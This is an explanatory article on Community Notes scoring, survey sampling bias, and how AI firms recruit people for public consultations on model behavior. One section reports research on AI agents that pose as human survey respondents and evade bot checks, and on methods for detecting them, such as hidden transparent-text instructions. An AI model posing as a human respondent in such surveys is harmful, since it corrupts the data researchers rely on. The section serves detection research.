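Waiting for more ratings may not solve this. Laprevotte looked at 152,749 older notes that had a high enough average for display but too few ratings. After the first day, 44.3% of them received no ratings from people whose ratings count, and 68.8% received none after three days.

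### Volunteers who differ from their own camp

The last row of the table describes a different problem. Suppose people in Ben's camp who distrust fact-checking stay away from Community Notes, and 60% of the camp's members who join approve of the note. The rule based on the less favorable camp now gives 60%. If a note needed approval from half of each camp to be displayed, this one would pass, even though most of Ben's camp would reject it.

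No one can detect the error from the ratings alone, because they look exactly as they would if 60% of the whole camp approved. More volunteers of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 of them, the estimate would be very close to 60%, still 20 points too high.

An unrepresentative pool could also make the rule too strict. Perhaps the people who join from Ben's camp are those who most enjoy arguing with Ana's, and only 20% of them approve of a note. The rule would then hide the note, even though the two camps could have accepted it.

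Pollsters deal with a similar problem by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. X could do this with age or sex if it collected that data, but the correction would work only if volunteers thought like other users of the same age and sex. In the example, the volunteers differ from other users in their trust in fact-checking, so X would need to know how common that trust is among users who never joined.

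### What the actual equation does

The rule based on the less favorable camp is a simplification. X's software places each rater on a continuous line and never takes the lower of two approval rates. A note's intercept is the rating the equation predicts from someone at the midpoint of the line, minus the general mood and that rater's generosity.

If Ana's camp is at +1 and Ben's is at −1, and we ignore the penalties and those two subtractions, the equation fits a straight line through 80% and 40%. Its prediction at the midpoint is then 60%, whichever camp is larger. If the volunteers from Ben's camp approve at 60% rather than 40%, the prediction rises to 70%, so a 20-point error in one camp moves the result by 10 points.

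The equation is less strict than the simplified rule, because strong support in one camp can partly offset weak support in the other. X's separate limit of 0.5 on a note's factor stops only the most divisive notes. The factor in this example is 0.2.

The protection against unequal camps is also less complete than the example suggests, because the software has to work out from the ratings where the midpoint lies. The penalty on large rater factors is smaller when most raters are near zero, which can pull the midpoint toward the larger camp. In the lopsided pool, the average contributor sits at +0.6. If the midpoint moved all the way there, the prediction would be

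60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72%

which is the same as the simple vote. The fitting procedure also penalizes large note intercepts, so the midpoint need not move that far.

The generosity term corrects for one kind of unusual volunteer. If the people who join from Ben's camp are more lenient about every note, the software can estimate that leniency and subtract it. It can't correct for them if they are more lenient only about certain notes, such as those correcting politicians from their own party. Their ratings of those notes would look like genuine agreement between the camps.

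### Simulations in which the right answer is known

The true helpfulness of a note on X is unknown, so it can't be compared with the note's score. Truong and colleagues therefore created artificial notes and raters and ran X's public code on them.

Each of their main simulated datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and every rater a true generosity and viewpoint. They matched the simulation to X's data on how many ratings each note receives, how many each person gives, and how often people answer Helpful. A note counted as deserving display if its true helpfulness and viewpoint met the core model's standards for the intercept and factor.

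The two main error measures are the suppression rate, the share of notes deserving display that the algorithm hides, and the pollution rate, the share of displayed notes that do not deserve to be displayed.

When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm did very well, with a suppression rate of 1.3% and a pollution rate of 7%. With realistic numbers of ratings, both rates were about 30–40%, even when raters were honest and unpolarized and did not prefer notes from their own side. The researchers then changed one of these conditions at a time.

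| Change | Deserving notes hidden | Displayed notes that do not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters become more polarized | Stays above 40% | Falls |
| Raters differ more in generosity | Rises above 80% | Falls |
| Notes become more polarized | Stays above 40% | Rises to almost 80% |
| People mostly rate notes from their own side | Rises | Rises |
| People mostly rate notes from the other side | Falls but remains high | Falls |

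Polarized raters are less of a problem than one might expect, probably because the algorithm can more easily estimate their viewpoints and detect when opponents agree. It does more damage when people rate only the notes that favor their own side, because the algorithm then can't compare ratings from both sides. If only one camp rates the notes that favor it, having thousands of the other camp's members in the pool makes little difference.

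The penalty on notes with few ratings is probably a major reason for the high suppression rates. The median note on X had 26 ratings by March 2025, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. A note with 26 ratings and a true helpfulness of 0.50 would score about 0.37 under Laprevotte's approximation and stay hidden.

The pollution rates make the favorable case look worse than it is, because a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as an error if the algorithm displays it, even though it is almost as good as one at 0.41. On average, the notes displayed in that case were only about 1% less helpful than those that should have appeared. The larger problem was that the public never saw some good notes.

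In the same simulations, bad raters making up 5–20% of the pool could suppress the notes they targeted, while other notes were largely unaffected. The share needed was smallest when the honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to side. The results were much the same with the rater helpfulness filter on or off.

The results are worrying even when all the simulated raters are honest, because those raters behaved as the scoring equation assumes and disagreed along only one dimension. Real people also differ by age, class, religion and much else. However, the size of the errors depends on the settings the researchers chose, and X's production system has features beyond the core model.

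The simulations do not directly test an unrepresentative pool, because the two camps were always the same size and the raters' generosity did not depend on their camp. Researchers could use the same code to test one by simulating a whole population, letting some kinds of people volunteer more often than others, and comparing the volunteers' verdicts with those of the whole population. They could then measure how far the midpoint moves when one camp is four times as large as the other, and how many notes wrongly pass when the smaller camp's volunteers are too favorable.

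### One scale for 13 countries

Bridging also depends on identifying the main divide between people. Twitter developed the scoring model in the United States, where researchers often describe politics on a single left-right scale. Agreement between left and right may mean little in other countries if people there disagree mainly about something else.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rebuilt the core scoring model from all the ratings up to March 1, 2025, and compared each note's position on the model's one-dimensional scale with the politics of the person whose post the note was about.

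The researchers estimated those people's politics from the members of parliament or Congress each person followed on X. They used an expert survey of political parties to convert these follows into positions on two scales, one from left to right and the other measuring hostility toward elites and institutions.

The model's line closely matched the party divide in the United States, with 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress on one side and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members on the other. It also reflected the main political divide in the other 12 countries. Given one note from each side of the line, someone who knew only where the post authors stood on their country's main divide could tell which note came from which side about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by guessing. The figure ranged from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland.

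That divide is not always the same as left against right. In Japan and Brazil, the line also reflected attitudes toward elites. A single line can combine two disagreements, but some information is lost. Suppose that a person's position is

position = 0.8 × left–right score + 0.6 × anti-elite score

The model places a left-wing critic of elites, with scores of −1 and +1, at −0.2 and a right-wing defender of elites, with scores of +1 and −1, at +0.2. These positions are close together even though the two raters disagree on both questions. If both like a note, the model therefore treats this as only modest evidence of agreement across a divide. If they disagree about a note, their positions explain little of the disagreement.

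The model also places people from every country on one shared line. In all 13 countries, notes on left-wing accounts' posts fell on the same side of the line and notes on right-wing accounts' posts fell on the other, although the equation does not require this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to people who rate notes from several countries. Of those who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6% had also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one.

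Ratings of American notes may therefore help determine a Japanese contributor's position on the line. This is useful if the same attitudes explain disputes in both countries, but it could obscure a dispute specific to Japan. The researchers found that the model predicted ratings about equally well in different countries, which suggests that it was not failing badly outside the United States.

X does not publicly link contributors to their ordinary accounts, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not measure the raters' politics in the same way. Their results are good evidence that the line follows real political divisions, but they do not establish that left-wing Brazilians who rate notes think like other left-wing Brazilians on X.

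### Why divisive notes stay hidden

The same study found that notes about elections were less likely to become Helpful than notes in general during four recent campaigns. The researchers identified election notes by keywords and counted notes from one month before each vote to one week after.

| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
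| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Among American notes on other subjects, 39.0% of those about scams became Helpful, compared with 5.5% of those about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Some of the difference may arise because it is easier to show that an account is fake than that a campaign claim is misleading. But bridging would produce a gap even if every note were equally accurate, because a correct note still needs support from people who dislike its conclusion.

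A more representative pool would not necessarily close this gap. If 80% of one camp and 40% of the other would approve of an accurate note, a representative set of raters would split the same way, and the note could still stay hidden. The low rate for election notes therefore results from requiring agreement and is not evidence that the wrong people volunteered.

X partly decides how much disagreement keeps a note hidden. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the ratio between the penalties on intercepts and factors arbitrary and point out that changing it would change how many notes appear to have broad support.

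The problem continued in the 2026 midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, examined false election claims and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them. That figure is a broader measure than the table's, because a false claim can go unflagged either when nobody writes a note or when raters disagree about one.

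### Ratings from randomly invited contributors

X has added a check that compares the ratings of people who find a note on their own with those of contributors chosen at random. X invites some contributors to rate particular notes and calculates a separate intercept from their answers, which are called population-sampled ratings. If the invited contributors like a note much less than its other raters do, X withholds the note.

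The filter applies when a note has at least eight population-sampled ratings, including some from each side of the line. It then blocks a note that would otherwise become Helpful if both of these conditions hold:

- the sampled intercept is 0.30 or lower
- the sampled intercept is more than 0.15 below the main one.

| Main intercept | Sampled intercept | Difference | Does the filter block the note? |
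|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | No |

X introduced the filter as a defense against manipulation. Unlike the check BetaNews described, which looks for unusual correlations between ratings, the filter can also catch a skewed group of raters who never coordinated. For example, a note might attract mostly admirers of the post's author, each of whom found it independently. A random invitation is more likely to reach contributors who would not otherwise have seen the post.

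The filter can only withhold notes. If the people who found a note on their own have unfairly kept it hidden, the filter cannot display it, even if invited contributors rate it highly. It therefore cannot correct the suppression of good notes, which was the more common error in most of Truong and colleagues' simulations.

Eight ratings is also a very small sample. If 75% of all contributors would mark a note Helpful, there is about an 11% chance that four or fewer of eight randomly chosen contributors will. If only half would, there is about a 14% chance that at least six of the eight will. X blocks fewer notes wrongly by requiring a substantial difference between the intercepts, but this also lets more errors of moderate size through.

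The penalty on notes with few ratings also complicates the comparison. By Laprevotte's approximation, eight ratings that average 0.5 above expectation produce an intercept of only 0.24. Unless X adjusts for this when it calculates the sampled intercept, the filter could block a note even if invited contributors like it as much as everyone else does.

Most importantly, X draws the sample from contributors and counts only those who respond to the invitation. In the library example, the librarian would phone a few of the 300 people who filled in a form and record the views of those who answer. These calls may correct for which forms the librarian read first, but not for the absence of the 9,700 cardholders who never filled one in.

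In the two-camp example, if 60% of contributors from Ben's camp approve of a note that only 40% of the camp's users would like, about 60% of a random sample of those contributors will approve too, and the filter won't detect a problem.

Suppose instead that 40% of the contributors from Ben's camp approve, the same share as in the whole camp, but 60% of those who chose to rate this note do. A random sample of contributors could reveal this error, but the predictions at the midpoint would be 70% for the ordinary raters and 60% for the invited ones. That difference of 0.10 is too small to trigger the filter.

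### Asking people outside the program

X can detect an error caused by who joins only if it also asks people who did not join. The surveys by Wojcik and colleagues did this. Both Democrats and Republicans gave higher ratings to the notes the bridging model selected, which is the best evidence so far that agreement among contributors extends to other users.

The surveys measured averages over a set of notes, so they could miss errors that cancel out, such as contributors overrating notes about one party and underrating notes about the other. They were also better suited to judging the notes the model selected than to finding good ones it had wrongly rejected. And they took place before the program opened worldwide, when far fewer people were rating notes, so they don't show whether today's contributors in Japan or Brazil agree with other users there.

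X has continued to test its scoring on people outside the ordinary rating process, showing notes from an experimental scoring method called the Gaussian Model to a random test group to gather feedback. Such a test can compare two versions of the algorithm under the same conditions, which the before-and-after studies of Community Notes cannot do.

A small survey could catch an error like the one in Ben's camp. If X asked 400 randomly chosen members of that camp about the note and 40% approved, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five points, so the volunteers' 60% would be well outside it. This assumes that the people who reply resemble those who don't, which X would have to check separately.

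X could not survey hundreds of users about every note, but it could survey them about a random sample of notes, both displayed and hidden. It could also ask each person to rate several older notes on which contributors had disagreed. Those ratings would place users on the same viewpoint scale as contributors, so X could compare users and volunteers with similar viewpoints. If volunteers on one side consistently rated certain kinds of notes 20 points higher than similar users did, X would have the data to correct for the difference.

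## What random sampling achieves and where it falls short

A survey of 400 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about five percentage points, whether they come from one town or from all of X's users. A pollster can calculate this before asking any questions because random selection does not depend on what people think. Pollsters cannot do the same for a pool of volunteers, however large.

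### Why the error can be calculated

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the difference between the average opinion in a sample and the average in the whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion. It is positive if people who hold the opinion are more likely to take part.
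- f is the share of the population that takes part.
- σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question it is 0.5 when people are evenly split, and smaller otherwise.

The derivation gives everyone in the population a 1 if they take part and a 0 if they don't. The error equals the covariance between these numbers and people's opinions, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this product by f gives the three terms above. The formula is therefore exact for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

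In the library example, suppose that all 200 of the people who receive a letter reply, and that the 10,000 cardholders are evenly split on Sunday opening. Then f is 0.02, the middle term is 7 and σ is 0.5. A lottery makes the correlation zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. That is about 0.01 here, so the typical error is

0.01 × 7 × 0.5 = 0.035

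or 3.5 points. Pollsters usually double this to get a 95% margin of error, which would be 7 points.

For the forms on the front desk, the library knows f but not ρ. It can't calculate ρ from the forms alone, because measuring a correlation with taking part requires comparing people who took part with people who didn't, and the forms cover only the first group. The library would need to learn the true answer some other way, as pollsters do from an election result.

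A lottery also works for every question at once. The same 200 people can answer about Sunday opening, late fees and a new café, and the correlation will typically be about 0.01 for each question. Volunteers might resemble the other cardholders on late fees but differ sharply from them on Sunday opening.

### How much a million volunteers can tell us

Community Notes had about 1.3 million raters by the end of 2025. Suppose that X has 500 million users, that they are evenly split on some question, and that the correlation between being a rater and answering yes is only 0.005. Then f is 0.0026, and the error is

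0.005 × √(0.9974/0.0026) × 0.5 = 0.049

The raters would report 54.9% support instead of 50%. To see how little information this is, we can calculate the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

equivalent sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.0026 / (0.9974 × 0.000025) ≈ 104

So 1.3 million volunteers would be about as accurate as 104 people chosen by lot. Yet anyone who treated the volunteers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of more data to make people more confident in a wrong answer.

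Even a correlation of 0.005 can reflect a meaningful difference in behavior. In this example, 0.285% of the people who would answer yes have become raters, compared with 0.235% of those who would answer no, so the first group is about 22% more likely to join. If the pool doubled in size and that ratio stayed the same, the result would still be 54.9%.

Nobody has measured this correlation for Community Notes, and it would differ between questions, but 0.005 is a realistic size. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large online survey of the 2016 US election, meaning that they were slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

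Size does help once most of the population takes part. Meng judges that records covering 80% of a population would probably be more accurate than a random survey of 1% with a 60% response rate. Half the population may not be enough, since a correlation of 0.05 between taking part and the answers given would make the results no more accurate than a random sample of 400 people.

### Three surveys of vaccination

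Surveys about vaccination can be checked against health authorities' counts of doses, whereas most opinion surveys can't be checked against the truth. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official figures for first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Responses | Source of respondents | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
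|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | Panel recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey did best by far, with a 95% confidence interval that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and almost never came close to the official figure. In April 2021, the survey was as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The official counts are not perfect, but even a 10% error could not explain a 14-point gap.

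Both of the large surveys also started with a random draw. Facebook drew only from its own active users, and the Census Bureau could contact only about 81% of the households on its address list. People then chose whether to answer. Ipsos, by contrast, recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people without internet at home. A random draw is not enough if it starts from an incomplete list or if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

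### Most people who are invited decline

In the United States, response rates have fallen for decades, even in the most expensive surveys. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate for the General Social Survey fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024, and that the rate for in-person interviews in the American National Election Studies fell from 70% to 33%. Telephone surveys average less than 10%.

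Refusals don't bias the result if the people who refuse would have given the same answers as everyone else. When their answers would have differed, self-selection biases the result even though the invitations were random. Suppose the library invites 2,000 cardholders at random and 660 reply, a rate of 33%. Cardholders are evenly split on Sunday opening, but 43% of the supporters reply and only 23% of the opponents do. The library receives 430 letters in favor and 230 against, and concludes that 65% of its members want Sunday opening. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about four points, but the actual error is 15 points. At the same reply rates, writing to all 10,000 cardholders would bring in five times as many letters but still show 65% in favor.

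Something similar seems to happen in election surveys. The American National Election Studies missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and Druckman and colleagues suggest that Trump supporters are less willing to accept invitations to such surveys. Surveys of volunteers generally predicted the vote as well or better. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that people who regularly take surveys for money include relatively more Trump supporters.

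A lottery still has an advantage when many people refuse, because the organizer has a list of everyone who was invited. The library can write again to the 1,340 people who did not reply, offer them a small payment, or check whether they borrow fewer books than the people who replied. It can't do any of this for people who walked past the forms on the desk. Druckman and colleagues make the same point about surveys in general, that refusal may cause a severe problem in a random sample but researchers at least know what the problem is.

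### What weighting can repair

Pollsters try to correct for refusal by weighting the replies. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the replies.

Suppose half of the cardholders are under 40, but they send only 20% of the replies. Each younger respondent then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each older respondent a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If 70% of younger cardholders and 40% of older ones want Sunday opening, true support is 55%. The table shows what the library would find if the younger respondents are typical of their age group, and if they are not.

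| | Younger people who reply | Older people who reply | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of their age group | 70% in favor | 40% in favor | 46% | 55% |
| Younger people with free weekdays reply more | 50% in favor | 40% in favor | 42% | 45% |

Weighting removes the whole error in the first case but only three of the 13 points in the second, because the younger people who replied have different views from those who didn't. The library could also weight by working hours, but only if it knew how many of its cardholders work on weekdays.

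The Census Bureau's vaccination survey had the same problem. Only 14% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. The bureau weighted the responses to correct this and to adjust for race, age and sex, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. People who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same age, race and education who ignored the invitation.

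Weighting also makes the result less certain, because it depends more on a few people. With weights of 2.5 and 0.625, 200 replies carry about as much information as 128 equally weighted ones. That loss of certainty is worth accepting when weighting removes a large error, but not when the traits used for weighting have little to do with the opinion.

Choosing the right traits for weighting is hard when nobody knows the true answer. Health authorities count vaccinations, but no public record shows how people think a chatbot should behave, so an organizer may never find out that the weights failed.

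### Lotteries in two stages

Serving on a citizens' assembly takes much more effort than answering a survey, since members meet to discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organizers choose members by lot (sortition), usually with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organizers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then hold a second lottery to select the members from those who accept.

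The pool tends to contain too many graduates because they are more likely to accept an invitation. For example, an organizer who wants a panel of 30 might invite 10,000 people in a country where 40% of adults are graduates.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Invited at random | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Accept | 200 (5%) | 100 (1.7%) |
| Seats under the quota | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of a seat after accepting | 6% | 18% |
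| Chance of a seat when invited | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Non-graduates who accepted were three times as likely to get a seat as graduates who did. This offset their lower acceptance rate, so graduates and non-graduates had the same average chance when the letters went out. But the quota can't correct for differences within each group between people who accept and people who don't. The 100 non-graduates who accepted may have more free time or more interest in politics than the 5,900 who didn't.

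Quotas become harder to meet when they cover several traits at once. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied set quotas on four to eight traits. The software organizers had been using filled seats one at a time, picking each person at random from those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. It usually produced a valid panel, but people with certain combinations of traits had almost no chance of being chosen.

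The researchers' algorithm, called LEXIMIN, considers whole panels instead of single seats:

1. It starts with a few possible panels that each meet every quota.
2. It gives each panel a probability, chosen so that the person in the pool with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the person with the second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it, and repeats the second step until no further panel would help.
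4. It draws one of the panels at random, using those probabilities.

The assembly with the most volunteers had 1,727 people for 110 seats. An equal lottery without quotas would have given each person a 6.4% chance of selection. The old software gave the least likely person a chance of at most 0.03%, while the LEXIMIN algorithm gave everyone at least 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of what an equal lottery would have given. In the median assembly, the old software gave 46% of the pool a lower chance than LEXIMIN's minimum. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation in Britain had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

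LEXIMIN makes selection fairer among people who agreed to take part, but it can't affect who agrees. Even a well-chosen assembly is too small to give precise percentages. Most of the ten panels had between 20 and 44 members, and a vote among 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if nobody had declined. An assembly is more useful for finding out which proposals a mixed group of people can support after studying a subject.

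Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, combines discussion of this kind with a survey. A random sample of people, often several hundred, answers a questionnaire. They then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, ask experts questions and answer the questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on a recommendation. The first set of answers estimates what the public thinks now, and the second what it might think if it were better informed. Organizers can also check whether the discussions attracted one side more than the other by comparing the first answers of people who come to them with those of people who only complete the questionnaire.

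### Quota samples from online panels

Recruiting by post is slow and expensive, so many researchers buy a quota sample from an online panel instead. People join these panels by clicking an advertisement or signing up on a website, usually to earn money. Members of a probability-based panel also answer surveys online, but they can join only if the company that runs the panel invites them, and it chooses whom to invite by drawing addresses at random.

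Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based samples, each of about 5,000 American adults, in the summer of 2021. Pew used the same weighting for all six and checked the results against government data on subjects such as work, health and voting.

| | Probability-based panels | Opt-in quota samples |
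|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions | 1–2% | 8% |
| Overestimate of turnout in 2020 | 8 or 9 points | 3 points or less |

The errors remained even though all three opt-in samples had quotas to match the population on age, sex, race and education. Pew attributes much of the error to bogus respondents, who say yes to nearly everything. Quotas may even attract them, because when a company is short of young Hispanic men, someone who wants the payment can claim to be one. This makes the sample look more representative but its answers less accurate.

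The opt-in samples were more accurate on voter turnout. People who accept an invitation to a probability-based panel are unusually likely to vote, and Pew's adjustments for volunteering and voter registration did not remove the difference. With either method, organizers will have trouble reaching people who have little interest in public affairs.

Quota samples are adequate for some purposes. Druckman and colleagues point out that experiments on quota samples often find effects in the same direction as experiments on random samples, because both versions of a question go to the same kinds of people. Quota samples are less reliable for estimating how many people hold an opinion. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as calling it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample.

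A British survey illustrates the risk. A YouGov survey for the Bible Society reported that the share of people attending church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with a notable rise among the young. The British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random sampling, found no such revival. According to Pew Research Center, Christian churchgoers made up 8% of people aged 18 to 34 in that survey in 2018 and 6% in 2024. YouGov found nothing wrong when it first checked its method, but a later check with better tools identified fraudulent respondents, particularly in the groups the study had emphasized. The Bible Society retracted the study in March 2026.

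### Answers written by AI

Fraud of this kind used to require a person or a crude script. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed nearly all the usual bot checks. This showed that AI can contaminate online surveys, but not how often it does.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure this on seven platforms. They first tested 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI agents but rarely flagged humans. One examined typing speed and rhythm. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that software would read but a person would not see. A third asked questions that are easy for an AI and hard for most people.

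Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, and 41% for respondents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The other five platforms fell between about 9% and 20%. Each sample had at most 205 people, so the 6% on Prolific was not clearly different from the rate among people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been humans who looked up answers or pasted in text.

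Contamination on this scale can change a survey's result. The researchers asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

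A study funded by Prolific gave a more reassuring estimate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The participants all had high approval ratings from earlier work, which probably lowered the figures. Westwood also objected that Prolific built the detection tool and has not let outsiders test it. The two studies give different estimates of how common AI agents are, but both found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere, so the choice of platform matters.

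Agents can avoid detection, but doing so is expensive. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes compared with 8.2 for a person. An agent like this would lose money, but someone who wanted to influence the result might still pay for it. The cost is likely to fall as models become cheaper.

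People who get help from a chatbot are harder to exclude, and they seem to be more common. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that about a third of Prolific participants in the summer of 2024 had used AI to answer open-ended questions, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). The AI-assisted answers were more alike and more positive, and hid differences between groups. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have used AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI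 and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use, but did not necessarily produce better answers.

These figures vary so much partly because the studies measured different things. An AI agent that answers a survey adds a respondent who does not exist. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph may still hold the opinion it expresses, but researchers will learn less about that person's reasons.

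Random selection mainly helps prevent fake respondents. If a researcher mails an invitation with a personal code to a randomly chosen address, nobody can use that code to enter the survey many times. The person who opens the letter can still paste the questions into a chatbot, and only an in-person interview comes close to ruling that out.

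## How consultations on AI behavior have recruited participants

AI companies that consult the public have relied mainly on opt-in online panels, though OpenAI has also invited comments from anyone. Taiwan's government came closer to random sampling by texting random phone numbers. Community Notes gives people more influence for having agreed with earlier results, but none of these organizers reports doing so.

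### An open call for comments

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Model Spec" aims to guide AI behavior*, the company wanted to start a public discussion and asked for comments. Respondents selected themselves, and people who follow AI news were much more likely than others to hear about the document.

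OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced a major revision based on comments from outside the company and its own research. A comment that points out an unclear rule is useful whoever sends it, but the outside comments can't show how many people would prefer a different rule.

Anthropic considered open recruitment in 2023 for a consultation it planned jointly with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organization that works on public input into AI. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the options: advertising on social media, writing opinion articles, asking the team's own contacts, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and letting members pass the invitation on. The team decided to pay a survey company for a sample of Americans instead.

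### Screening for people who follow AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 people through the survey company PureSpectrum to draft a version with public input. They sought a sample that matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region. They could not include race because they were limited to the traits that PureSpectrum tracked.

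Two screening questions considerably narrowed the group to people who had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, many participants were confused and submitted spam or statements unrelated to AI.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT was not enough to pass. Suppose that 30% of adults would pass both questions, that 80% of them want chatbots to answer medical questions, and that only 50% of other adults do. True support is then

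0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

but the consultation would report 80%. Matching the sample on age, gender, income and region would not fix this. Anthropic's account does not state how many people failed the screening or what participants earned.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their native language. That rule excludes few Americans but many people in Mexico or Japan, and the Mexicans and Japanese who pass are probably more educated than average. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias.

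OpenAI does not say which company or website it used to find these people, or what it paid them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group was closer to a quota sample or to a group that answered an open call.

### Panels in many countries

Meta has consulted larger groups through its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab using the Deliberative Polling method. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum on what principles should guide chatbots. The target population was all adults in four countries that Meta chose.

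The polling firm YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels. It interviewed panel members, asked whether they wanted to join a weekend of online discussions, and invited most of those who said yes.

| Country | Interviewed | Interested | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4,003 | 1,533 | 1,061 | 336 |
| Germany | 4,272 | 1,296 | 1,005 | 402 |
| Spain | 3,987 | 1,290 | 940 | 414 |
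| United States | 4,082 | 1,357 | 968 | 393 |
| Total | 16,344 | 5,476 | 3,974 | 1,545 |

About a third of the people YouGov interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those it invited did. At that rate, if YouGov had invited everyone who was interested, about 13 of every 100 people interviewed would have taken part.

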